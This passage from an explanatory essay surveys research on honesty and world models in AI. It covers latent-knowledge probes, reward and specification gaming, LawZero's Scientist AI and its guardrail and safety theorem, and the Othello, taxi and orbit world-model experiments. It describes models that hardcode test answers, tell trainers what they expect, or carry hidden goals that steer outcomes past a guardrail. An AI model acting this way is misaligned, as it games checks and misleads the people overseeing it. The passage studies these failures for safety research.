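The distinction is sound, but it shows only that a process can still be reasoning when its information is bad. An assistant working from the warehouse's double-counted ledger can calculate the next order without error and still order too few items. True answers require the right information as well as a good search. The search also needs a record of its current state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, that record includes the positions of the tiles, which is a small world model even if nobody calls it one.

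The same paper weakens the argument from vanished errors. Nwadike and colleagues note that a system can reach a right answer by recalling text it has seen, or by association, without any search. A person may have to reason through their fourth school mathematics problem but may solve the 10,001st by habit. A later model's success on Marcus's prompts could also come from recall or association. They recommend checking the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and changing a step to see whether the answer changes.

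### From representing the truth to reporting it

One of Alexander's retests shows how a network can have the right information without giving it. Marcus had prompted GPT-2 with "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted "Spanish" as a mistake, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. The newer GPT-3 also continued with "Spanish". Alexander thought this reasonable, because Americans writing in English seldom announce that they are fluent in it. The prompt called for a likely piece of autobiography rather than a fact about Trenton. When Alexander instead had GPT-3 complete a sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up there, it supplied "English".

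If a network already represents what is true, honesty training only has to make the network use that representation whenever it answers a question, not teach it the facts. How hard this is depends on how simply the network represents truth. If a single direction in its activations separates true statements from false ones, a small change to the weights might be enough.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling their method which statements were true. They answered each yes-or-no question both ways and recorded the network's activations for each version. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to assign the "yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" version a probability p⁻. The probe had to make this quantity as small as possible:

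(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an adjusted reading of the models' own answers. It also worked in some cases where the researchers had prompted a model to answer falsely. These results modestly support the idea that a network can contain more accurate information than its answers convey.

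It is less clear that the probe finds the network's belief. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair scores well under the formula, including "most people would say this is true". *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* calls features with this limited consistency "truth-like". Its author raised the concern with Burns, who replied that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find odder features. Later experiments have found settings where the method picks out some other prominent feature.

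### Whether imperfect rewards are enough

Suppose the network does represent the truth, and a developer wants to reward it for reporting its beliefs accurately. A reviewer of the Burns paper pointed out in an online discussion that the developer must already know whether each report matches what the network believes, and finding that out was the original problem. Training might instead produce a system that reports what people think it believes.

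One commenter disagreed, arguing that the rewards need not always be right. If they usually are, the network might still develop a connection from its world model to its answers. The reply draws on *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay in which the researcher Alex Turner argues that reward is best understood by its effect on a network, which is to strengthen the computations that led to it. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog when its front paws are slightly off the ground. This is not the behaviour the trainer wants, but rewarding it helps to build that behaviour.

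The commenter supported this with the details of PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO strengthens an action a, taken in state s, roughly in proportion to its advantage:

A(s, a) = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here R is the reward, V is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. When rewards are rare, R is usually zero, and most of the adjustment comes from V. The developer's verdicts therefore affect the network indirectly, and a list of them isn't enough to predict what it will learn. This is a good reason not to assume that one mistaken reward ruins the training. But V learns from the same verdicts, so if they are systematically wrong, V will learn to predict the mistakes too.

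Mistaken rewards do more damage when the network can predict them. Suppose a trainer marks one answer in ten wrongly. If the mistakes are random, a network that always gives the true answer earns the reward 90 per cent of the time, and no other strategy can earn more, because the questions don't help it predict the mistakes. If the mistakes all come from common misconceptions, true answers still earn the reward 90 per cent of the time, but answers that agree with the trainer earn it every time.

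Someone who accepts Turner's account can reply that training doesn't always find the habit that would get the most reward, because it reinforces only what the network does. If the network learns early to report truthfully, it may seldom repeat a misconception and so seldom be rewarded for it. This could happen, but common misconceptions appear many times in a language model's training text, so the model will probably produce them often enough for a mistaken trainer to reward some. The reviewer raised a related problem. If trainers reward only answers that are easy to verify, the network may learn to answer simple factual questions correctly and make up the rest.

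Turner's premise is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do produce systems that aim at reward. In 2022 Turner reasoned that a system would not know about reward early in training, so training could hardly reinforce a desire for it. Writing as TurnTrout, he now accepts that language models have read about reward before that training begins. He still thinks that they rarely pursue the reward signal for its own sake, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never altered its own reward function, even though it could.

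Turner does find "specification gaming" in current models, where a system meets the letter of a task in a way nobody intended. For example, a model asked to write a function may instead write code that contains the expected answer to each test. This is the more serious problem for honesty, because it can happen without the system having reward as a goal. If a hurried trainer approves answers that sound candid and careful, training strengthens whatever produced them, whether or not it drew on what the network represents as true. An honest network and one that gives the answers trainers expect will respond identically wherever the trainers are right. To tell them apart, a developer needs questions that the trainers get wrong but the network has the information to answer, and another way to establish the correct answers.

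## Bengio's proposal: a predictor trained to estimate what is true

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to train a network to estimate how probable a statement is, given everything in its training data. This would avoid the problem of mistaken trainers, because answers would no longer be graded by approval. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as imagining machines with no self and no goals, "like a scientist who knows a lot of stuff".

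Bengio objects to both stages of training today's language models. In the first, a network learns to continue text written by people, who often write to persuade or sell, and it can pick up those aims along with the facts. In the second, developers reward it for responses that people like. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, describes Bengio's alternative as training AI to model what is actually true.

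### Recording who said what

Even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrongly wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. A network that learns to continue Ptolemy's text learns to repeat his mistake, but one that learns to explain why he wrote it need not treat the claim as true.

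LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training text first. A program would turn nearly every sentence into a record of a "communication act", which states who said it, where and when. This works even for "Hello!", because "Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. In a recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called this step a "truthification pipeline", and LawZero now calls it contextualization. A second grammatical form, the factual syntax, marks direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems.

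The factual form can also express a hypothesis that nobody has checked. Suppose the data record that a Flat Earth Society page claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training procedure must then include "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" among the possible explanations of that record, and the network must give it a probability. Such a hypothesis is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly and the network must infer from other evidence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this makes the network assign each claim a probability without asserting that the claim is true.

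Users could then ask a question in either form. A reader could take Marcus's Trenton prompt as a question about what someone might write or about what language people there usually speak. In Bengio's design, these two questions would be visibly different.

LawZero has not published a finished program for the rewriting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio wrote with 15 co-authors, only lists the requirements such a program must meet. One requirement is to default to communication acts, because the predictor treats anything recorded as fact as certain. A falsehood recorded as fact would do the same kind of damage as a wrong birthplace in Harry Shearer's database record.

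### The Bayesian posterior

The network's probabilities should approach the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with some initial ones and updating them on all the evidence. The initial probability of a theory T is its prior, P(T). Bayes' rule updates it according to how well the theory predicts the data D:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / P(D).

Bengio's prior favours theories with short descriptions. To find the probability of a statement y, one averages the answers of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

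P(y | D) = Σ P(y | T, D) · P(T | D).

If two theories explain past weather equally well, and one gives a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow while the other gives 50, the predictor should answer 70 per cent, the average of the two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal by Bengio and 12 colleagues, warns that a system that ignores competing explanations can be both wrong and overconfident.

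The same rule applies to claims that people make. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A certain website would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. The website asserts it. The posterior is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.003.

The claim is now about three times as probable as before and still almost certainly false.

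Suppose a thousand other sites copy the first. If the system's theory includes the copying, the posterior stays at 0.003, because the copies would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. If the system instead treats the sites as independent sources as reliable as the first, each one triples the odds that the claim is true. Seven sites, including the first, would raise the probability to about 69 per cent, and a thousand would make the claim practically certain.

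Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, but they expect Scientist AI to learn more about the people who wrote the pages. The source labels alone would not be enough, since the system also has to work out which sources are independent. Dates, shared wording and shared mistakes might help.

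Nobody can compute the exact posterior over every possible theory, so LawZero would train a neural network, the Predictor, whose answer Q(y | x) approximates the posterior probability of y in context x. The training loss must be zero when Q equals the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Trainers do not grade the answers, so their misconceptions affect the Predictor only as evidence about what people say.

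### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 20 per cent, but a forecast of 99 per cent would start a run on the bank and make failure 99 per cent likely. Either forecast would be accurate once published, but a forecaster trained on what happens next would score better by forecasting 99 per cent, because the outcome would be nearly certain. Training would then favour forecasts that cause bank runs, even though nobody wanted one.

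LawZero's rule against this is called consequence invariance. The training data stay fixed, and developers may not use what happened after a predictor's answers went out to reward it or to choose between saved versions of it. They can record those events as ordinary data for training a later system.

The Predictor must still understand that a forecast can start a bank run. So its training includes hypothetical questions of the form "If the published answer were q, how probable would the failure be?" Once the system is in use, ordinary program code around the Predictor, which LawZero calls the scaffold, looks for an answer that remains correct after publication:

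q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

Here "do" means that someone sets the answer from outside, so the choice of answer is not evidence about the bank. When several answers qualify, the scaffold chooses by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to choose the answer with less risk of harm, the scaffold will publish 20 per cent.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also states consequence invariance formally. If two predictors differ only by a swap of futures that the prior treats as equally likely, training must treat the two predictors alike. Bengio and his co-authors illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, with the published forecast setting the chance of each move. A predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number to 10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. But if a predictor respects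 the mirror symmetry between positive and negative numbers and pushes up at 3, it must push down equally hard at −3, so it can't steer toward 10 from every starting point. It could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper leaves open.

### A generator and an estimator

A system that only returned probabilities could not come up with new hypotheses. LawZero therefore pairs the Predictor, also called the estimator, with a generator that proposes explanations. The generator doesn't have to be neutral or even honest, because the estimator evaluates what it proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to computer science methods in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

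Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help with a lung disease. The generator produces a possible explanation, that the drug works by blocking a certain enzyme. The estimator assigns a probability of 0.6 that the drug blocks the enzyme. It also assigns a probability that the drug helps, which is 0.7 if the drug blocks the enzyme and 0.1 if it doesn't. The overall probability that the drug helps is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The real system would average over several such sets of hypotheses. The doctor sees the reasoning along with the number, so a colleague who knows that the drug doesn't block the enzyme can point out which step is wrong.

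This part of the system is explicit because the generator states causal claims in ordinary language that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that these claims make explicit some fragments of a world model that was previously only implicit in the estimator. They eventually want to give the system a full causal world model, but until then most of its world model stays in the estimator's weights. A reader can dispute the claim about the enzyme but cannot directly change it in the estimator the way a clerk can correct Mr Thompson's address. The system would give Marcus a readable argument for each answer, but not the persistent record he asks for.

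The estimator also serves as a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the estimator predicts how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero also wants to use the estimator to check actions proposed by other companies' AI agents.

### The safety argument of June 2026

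*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026, defines "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest predictor's answers depend on its prior, its data and the theories it can represent, and not on any preference about the answers' effects. The answers can still be wrong. This definition differs from defining honesty as saying what one believes. The two definitions coincide for the ideal posterior, because the probability it assigns is also the answer it gives. A trained network only approximates that posterior, and it may contain information that its answers leave out.

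Bengio and his co-authors first argue that the Predictor will be accurate. One result concerns overconfidence, as when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95 per cent and the posterior gives it less than 90. They prove that with enough training, such cases become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask it. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all of those questions. An overconfident answer like the one above is more than five percentage points off, so it can't persist where the answers converge. The proof doesn't establish that a real network would converge in this way.

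The second argument is about harm. Training might produce a predictor that is accurate in general but wrong in just the pattern that lets some harmful plan succeed. The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. It sorts predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are still random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

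probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band were dangerous, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The proof adds up the bands and needs no further facts about neural networks. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on the values of C and R, and Bengio and his co-authors concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this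 is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal that favors the dangerous predictors.

Readers who doubt the assumption about C can rely on a simpler result. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result requires the posterior's answers to be safe as a whole, and many individually acceptable answers could still be harmful together.

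LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates. If the training data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the guardrail may let through instructions for using it, and the predictor will not count as dangerous under the theorem.

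### Withholding without lying

In his 2025 talk, Bengio claimed that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The result about overconfidence explains how it could withhold knowledge without lying. Suppose the evidence in the training data implies a theorem, but the Predictor has not derived it and gives it a 50 per cent chance. The Predictor has failed to report something that follows from its data, but this does not count as overconfidence, because the definition covers only confident assertions of falsehoods.

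Bengio and his co-authors accept that the network might even contain the deduction in its hidden layers without expressing it. Getting a system to report all the knowledge it contains is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which they say they have only partly mitigated. The generator has to state its hypotheses in words, and the training loss penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, but both checks could miss knowledge that is never expressed in words.

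The claim that the Predictor "will not lie" is also stronger than what they prove. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. The posterior it approximates can also assign high probability to a false statement if the data are misleading. A user who trusts a 99 per cent answer is therefore relying on the data and the quality of the approximation, as well as on the system's lack of motives.

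### Truth or consensus

On most subjects, the network will never receive a record marked as fact. For history or psychology, its data will mostly be what people have said. A hidden variable labelled "x is true" might then come to mean "informed people agree that x", which would also predict their statements well. The probe built by Burns and colleagues had a similar problem, since "most people would say this is true" passed its consistency test.

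Bengio answers that facts usually explain more than opinions do. If a compound has some property, that one fact explains laboratory measurements, textbook statements and remarks in several languages. A theory based only on opinions would need a separate explanation for each. The same words also appear in measurements, contradictions and translations, so the network would need longer theories if it gave "x is true" a private meaning. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he says he expects the system to generalise through language to properties of the world that it has never observed.

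This argument is persuasive where measurements bear on the claim. The Earth's shape affects so many observations that even a large group of believers in a flat Earth could not outweigh them. The argument is weaker where all the evidence is testimony. The website illustration assumes the figures of 0.9 and 0.3, but a real system would have to learn a source's reliability from claims it can check some other way. If every historian of a period relied on the same lost forgery, the posterior would probably favour the forger's story too, though a good Bayesian system might at least report more doubt than the historians do.

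Bengio and his co-authors assume that factual explanations dominate, but they treat this as something to test. They suggest asking about the same claim in both grammatical forms and checking whether the answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated. A more informative test would use claims that most sources get wrong but measurements can settle. They also say that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth.

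### Answers that nobody published

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem. If the scaffold publishes a 20 per cent forecast for the bank, nobody will observe what would have happened after a 99 per cent forecast. The same problem arose in Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku's example of a boat in a hidden current.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. That would teach the system about self-fulfilling forecasts in general, but a bank run might not resemble the artificial cases. The guardrail has the same weakness, because it compares what would happen if the scaffold released an answer or withheld it.

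### Are dangerous predictors rare?

There is also an objection to the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare. One commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objects that its examples start with an advanced agent locked in a box, whereas developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations. Another replies that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because goal-directed reasoning is more general than a collection of rules of thumb.

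If the second commenter is right, goal-directed predictors could be common among accurate predictors even if they are very rare among random networks. Such predictors would also undermine the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which assumes that the 10,000 errors are independent, because a single hidden goal could produce all of them.

Bengio and his co-authors reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that a hidden goal still has to produce false safety judgements, which raise the training loss because the training questions must include enough about safety. But a predictor that misjudges only a few critical cases may still have a very low loss. They concede in the appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where many different networks have similar loss.

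They propose to test the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not prove it.

### What LawZero has built so far

No published experiment yet shows how accurate or honest a Scientist AI is. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their own activations. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had not settled on a final product and that its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

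Early versions of the predictor may not meet the conditions of the safety argument. TRT World reported that, at the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then seek funding to train at the scale of the leading systems. The safety argument assumes a network that starts from random weights, because a pretrained language model may already have picked up goals from human text. Bengio and his co-authors say that retraining an existing model could still provide evidence about the approach. Such an experiment could test whether source labels and the new training objective make answers better calibrated, but not whether dangerous predictors are rare from the start.

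Bengio said in 2025 that the guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Many customers also want agents, but a pure predictor does not act. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one could build an agent by asking the Predictor which action would probably achieve the user's goal safely. An agent that searches hard for a high-scoring action may find one that the Predictor misjudges, so he wants the Predictor to estimate its own reliability and reject questions where its reliability is low. He believes the safety argument's mathematics extends to agents built this way, but the June 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor.

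## Whether trained systems already contain world models

Bengio's Predictor would keep most of its world model in its weights, as a language model does. Marcus doubts that training produces a sound model in the weights. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training must produce one in agents that can achieve a wide range of goals in their environment. An observer can use such an agent's choices to calculate roughly how the environment responds to each action. The proof is partly an answer to Brooks, who held that an intelligent machine could act on what it senses without modelling the world.

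### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns the probability P that an action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A full set of these probabilities is a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense. The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals, in a fixed order, that a goal may contain. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

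Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that swings shut after each try, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. An observer tells the robot to turn left or right and then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot can't affect how often a push works, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely outcome.

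When r is 2, there is a 38 per cent chance that the door opens at most twice and a 62 per cent chance that it opens more often, so an optimal robot turns right. When r is 3, the chances are 65 and 35 per cent, so it turns left. The observer sees only the turns, but can infer from them that the median number of openings is three, so P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the range. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would make the same turns here, because turning left when r is 2 would succeed only 62 per cent as often as turning right. This robot might choose wrongly when the two chances are closer, which makes the observer's estimate less precise.

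Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. If P is 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. If P is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.021, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might act as though a one-in-a-hundred event never happened and still meet the condition. To guarantee an error of no more than half of P, the agent would have to handle goals with about 880 subgoals. The theorem therefore guarantees little about rare events, such as an uncommon side effect of a drug.

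An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it does so for all goals of up to 501 subgoals, its choices are enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To open the door on the next move, a robot needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It will push rather than pull if pushing works 30 per cent of the time and pulling 10 per cent, and it will make the same choice if the figures are 90 and 80. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't work out useful bounds on P from the choices of an agent that is optimal at immediate goals, so that agent may not need a world model.

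The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The second assumption would fail if a robot could permanently break the door's hinge. The agent must also be deterministic, always acting the same way given the same goal and history.

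The theorem also requires a high level of competence, although its proof uses only a small subset of the goals. Richens and colleagues tested agents that lacked this competence, training them in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

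Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves out some causal information. If two features of the environment change together at each step, the probabilities usually don't show which one causes the other. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing the causal direction, but it may need to know it to adapt to a changed environment.

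### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the assumptions. His version allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that chose its turn by flipping a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its turns would give no information about the door. Randomising also makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, goals of depth 101 determine P to within about 0.12, compared with 0.075 under the original theorem.

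His version also allows the agent to see only part of the state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the right first choice an agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. But the right first choice depends on P, so the agent's choices still reveal P. He notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for being slow. The result does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

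Both theorems show that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but an observer has to set the agent many carefully chosen goals to extract a single probability. Richens and colleagues also say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. The agent also might not report what its choices reveal. For example, an observer could work out from the reorders of the warehouse assistant with the selling habit that it was relying on a ledger figure of 40 while it told customers 20.

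It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to chatbots. The proofs assume that an agent can achieve long sequences of subgoals in a given environment, and answering questions well does not show that a language model can do this.

### The Othello board

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for a world model more directly. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network of the kind used for language models on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of its own colour. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, such as A4, so a reader has to work through the flips to know a disc's colour twenty moves later.

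The researchers gave the network no information about the board or the rules. They chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but has far too many possible games to memorise. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). It trained on games of random legal moves, so it was learning which moves were allowed rather than how to win.

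The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. To find out whether it represented the board, the researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. They then edited the activations so that a probe would read a different disc on a chosen square, and the network's predictions shifted toward moves that were legal on the edited board. This is stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone, because it indicates that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves.

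A researcher can also miss a world model by probing for it in the wrong form. Nanda and his co-authors could read the board more easily when they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but the network's activations matched the first much more simply.

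The result doesn't seem to depend on that particular network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen. Using a method that didn't need labelled boards, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The features were similar across models.

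### Taxi routes and detours

A network can predict the next step almost perfectly and still lack a coherent world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with New York taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on routes written as sequences of turns, then asked for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The training routes were shortest paths in one version and random walks through the streets in another.

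The usual check is whether each predicted turn is possible at the current intersection. But many intersections allow the same turns, so a network can pass without tracking where the taxi is. Vafa and his co-authors used a stricter test, which compares two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The possible continuations from there are identical, so a network that represents the taxi's position should accept the same ones after either route.

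The network trained on random walks scored 100 per cent on this test when the researchers compared only single next turns. When they also compared longer continuations, its score fell to 50 per cent, meaning that in half the comparisons the network treated one location as though it were two.

The researchers also tried detours, in which they replaced the network's predicted move with another legal one and let it continue. They tested the taxi routes and two versions of Othello-GPT this way. The Othello-GPT trained on random games played almost perfectly whatever the detours, but the one trained on championship games immediately started making illegal moves. These results matched those of the stricter test, in which only the version trained on random games had recovered the true board.

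The difference in training data probably explains this. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games rarely include the positions that bad moves lead to. A network trained on these games can predict well by learning what usually happens in strong play. Random games cover many more positions, and a rule for updating the board is more useful for predicting those than any collection of familiar patterns. Richens and colleagues' theorem has a similar condition, since an agent must have a model only if it can handle a sufficiently varied set of goals.

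### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns those laws.

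Researchers simulated ten million sequences, each describing the planets of one solar system, and trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions. The network made accurate predictions for new solar systems. One step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict forces instead of positions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

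F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already represented masses and distances in order to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this. For the planets of our own solar system, the researchers supplied the correct force for 1 per cent of the positions. The network predicted the rest poorly.

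They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Five searches, each on a different sample of systems, returned five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

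Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version with three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses stay the same within one solar system, so a solver only has to notice that the numbers are inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Most of the predictions were poor.

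These three models were trained on a great deal of text about Newton's law and could presumably have stated it, but they either didn't identify it as relevant or didn't apply it correctly. The test used only five solar systems, though, and newer models may do better.

### Why the orbit network missed gravity

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to specific choices in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. The failure therefore may not show that such networks can learn curves without being able to learn what causes them.

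One was tokenization, the step that turns data into the discrete symbols a network takes as input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, a token is an arbitrary list of numbers, so two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as two distant ones. The network has to learn from data which intervals are close together, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

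Using fewer intervals helped. In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But using very few intervals makes the positions too coarse for accurate predictions.

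Giving the network plain coordinates would avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong positions. With that change, plain coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

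The network now predicted well, but it still didn't represent gravity accurately. The remaining obstacle was its long context, meaning the number of earlier positions it could use. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. Given only two, it doesn't have enough points to do this. If rᵢ is the planet's position at step i and Δt is the time between steps, the next position is approximately

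rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − GM (rᵢ / |rᵢ|³) Δt².

The part 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ is where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The rest is the pull of a sun of mass M at the origin. A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate the pull to predict well.

Liu and colleagues found what this reasoning predicts. When the network had a context of two positions, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When the context was 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

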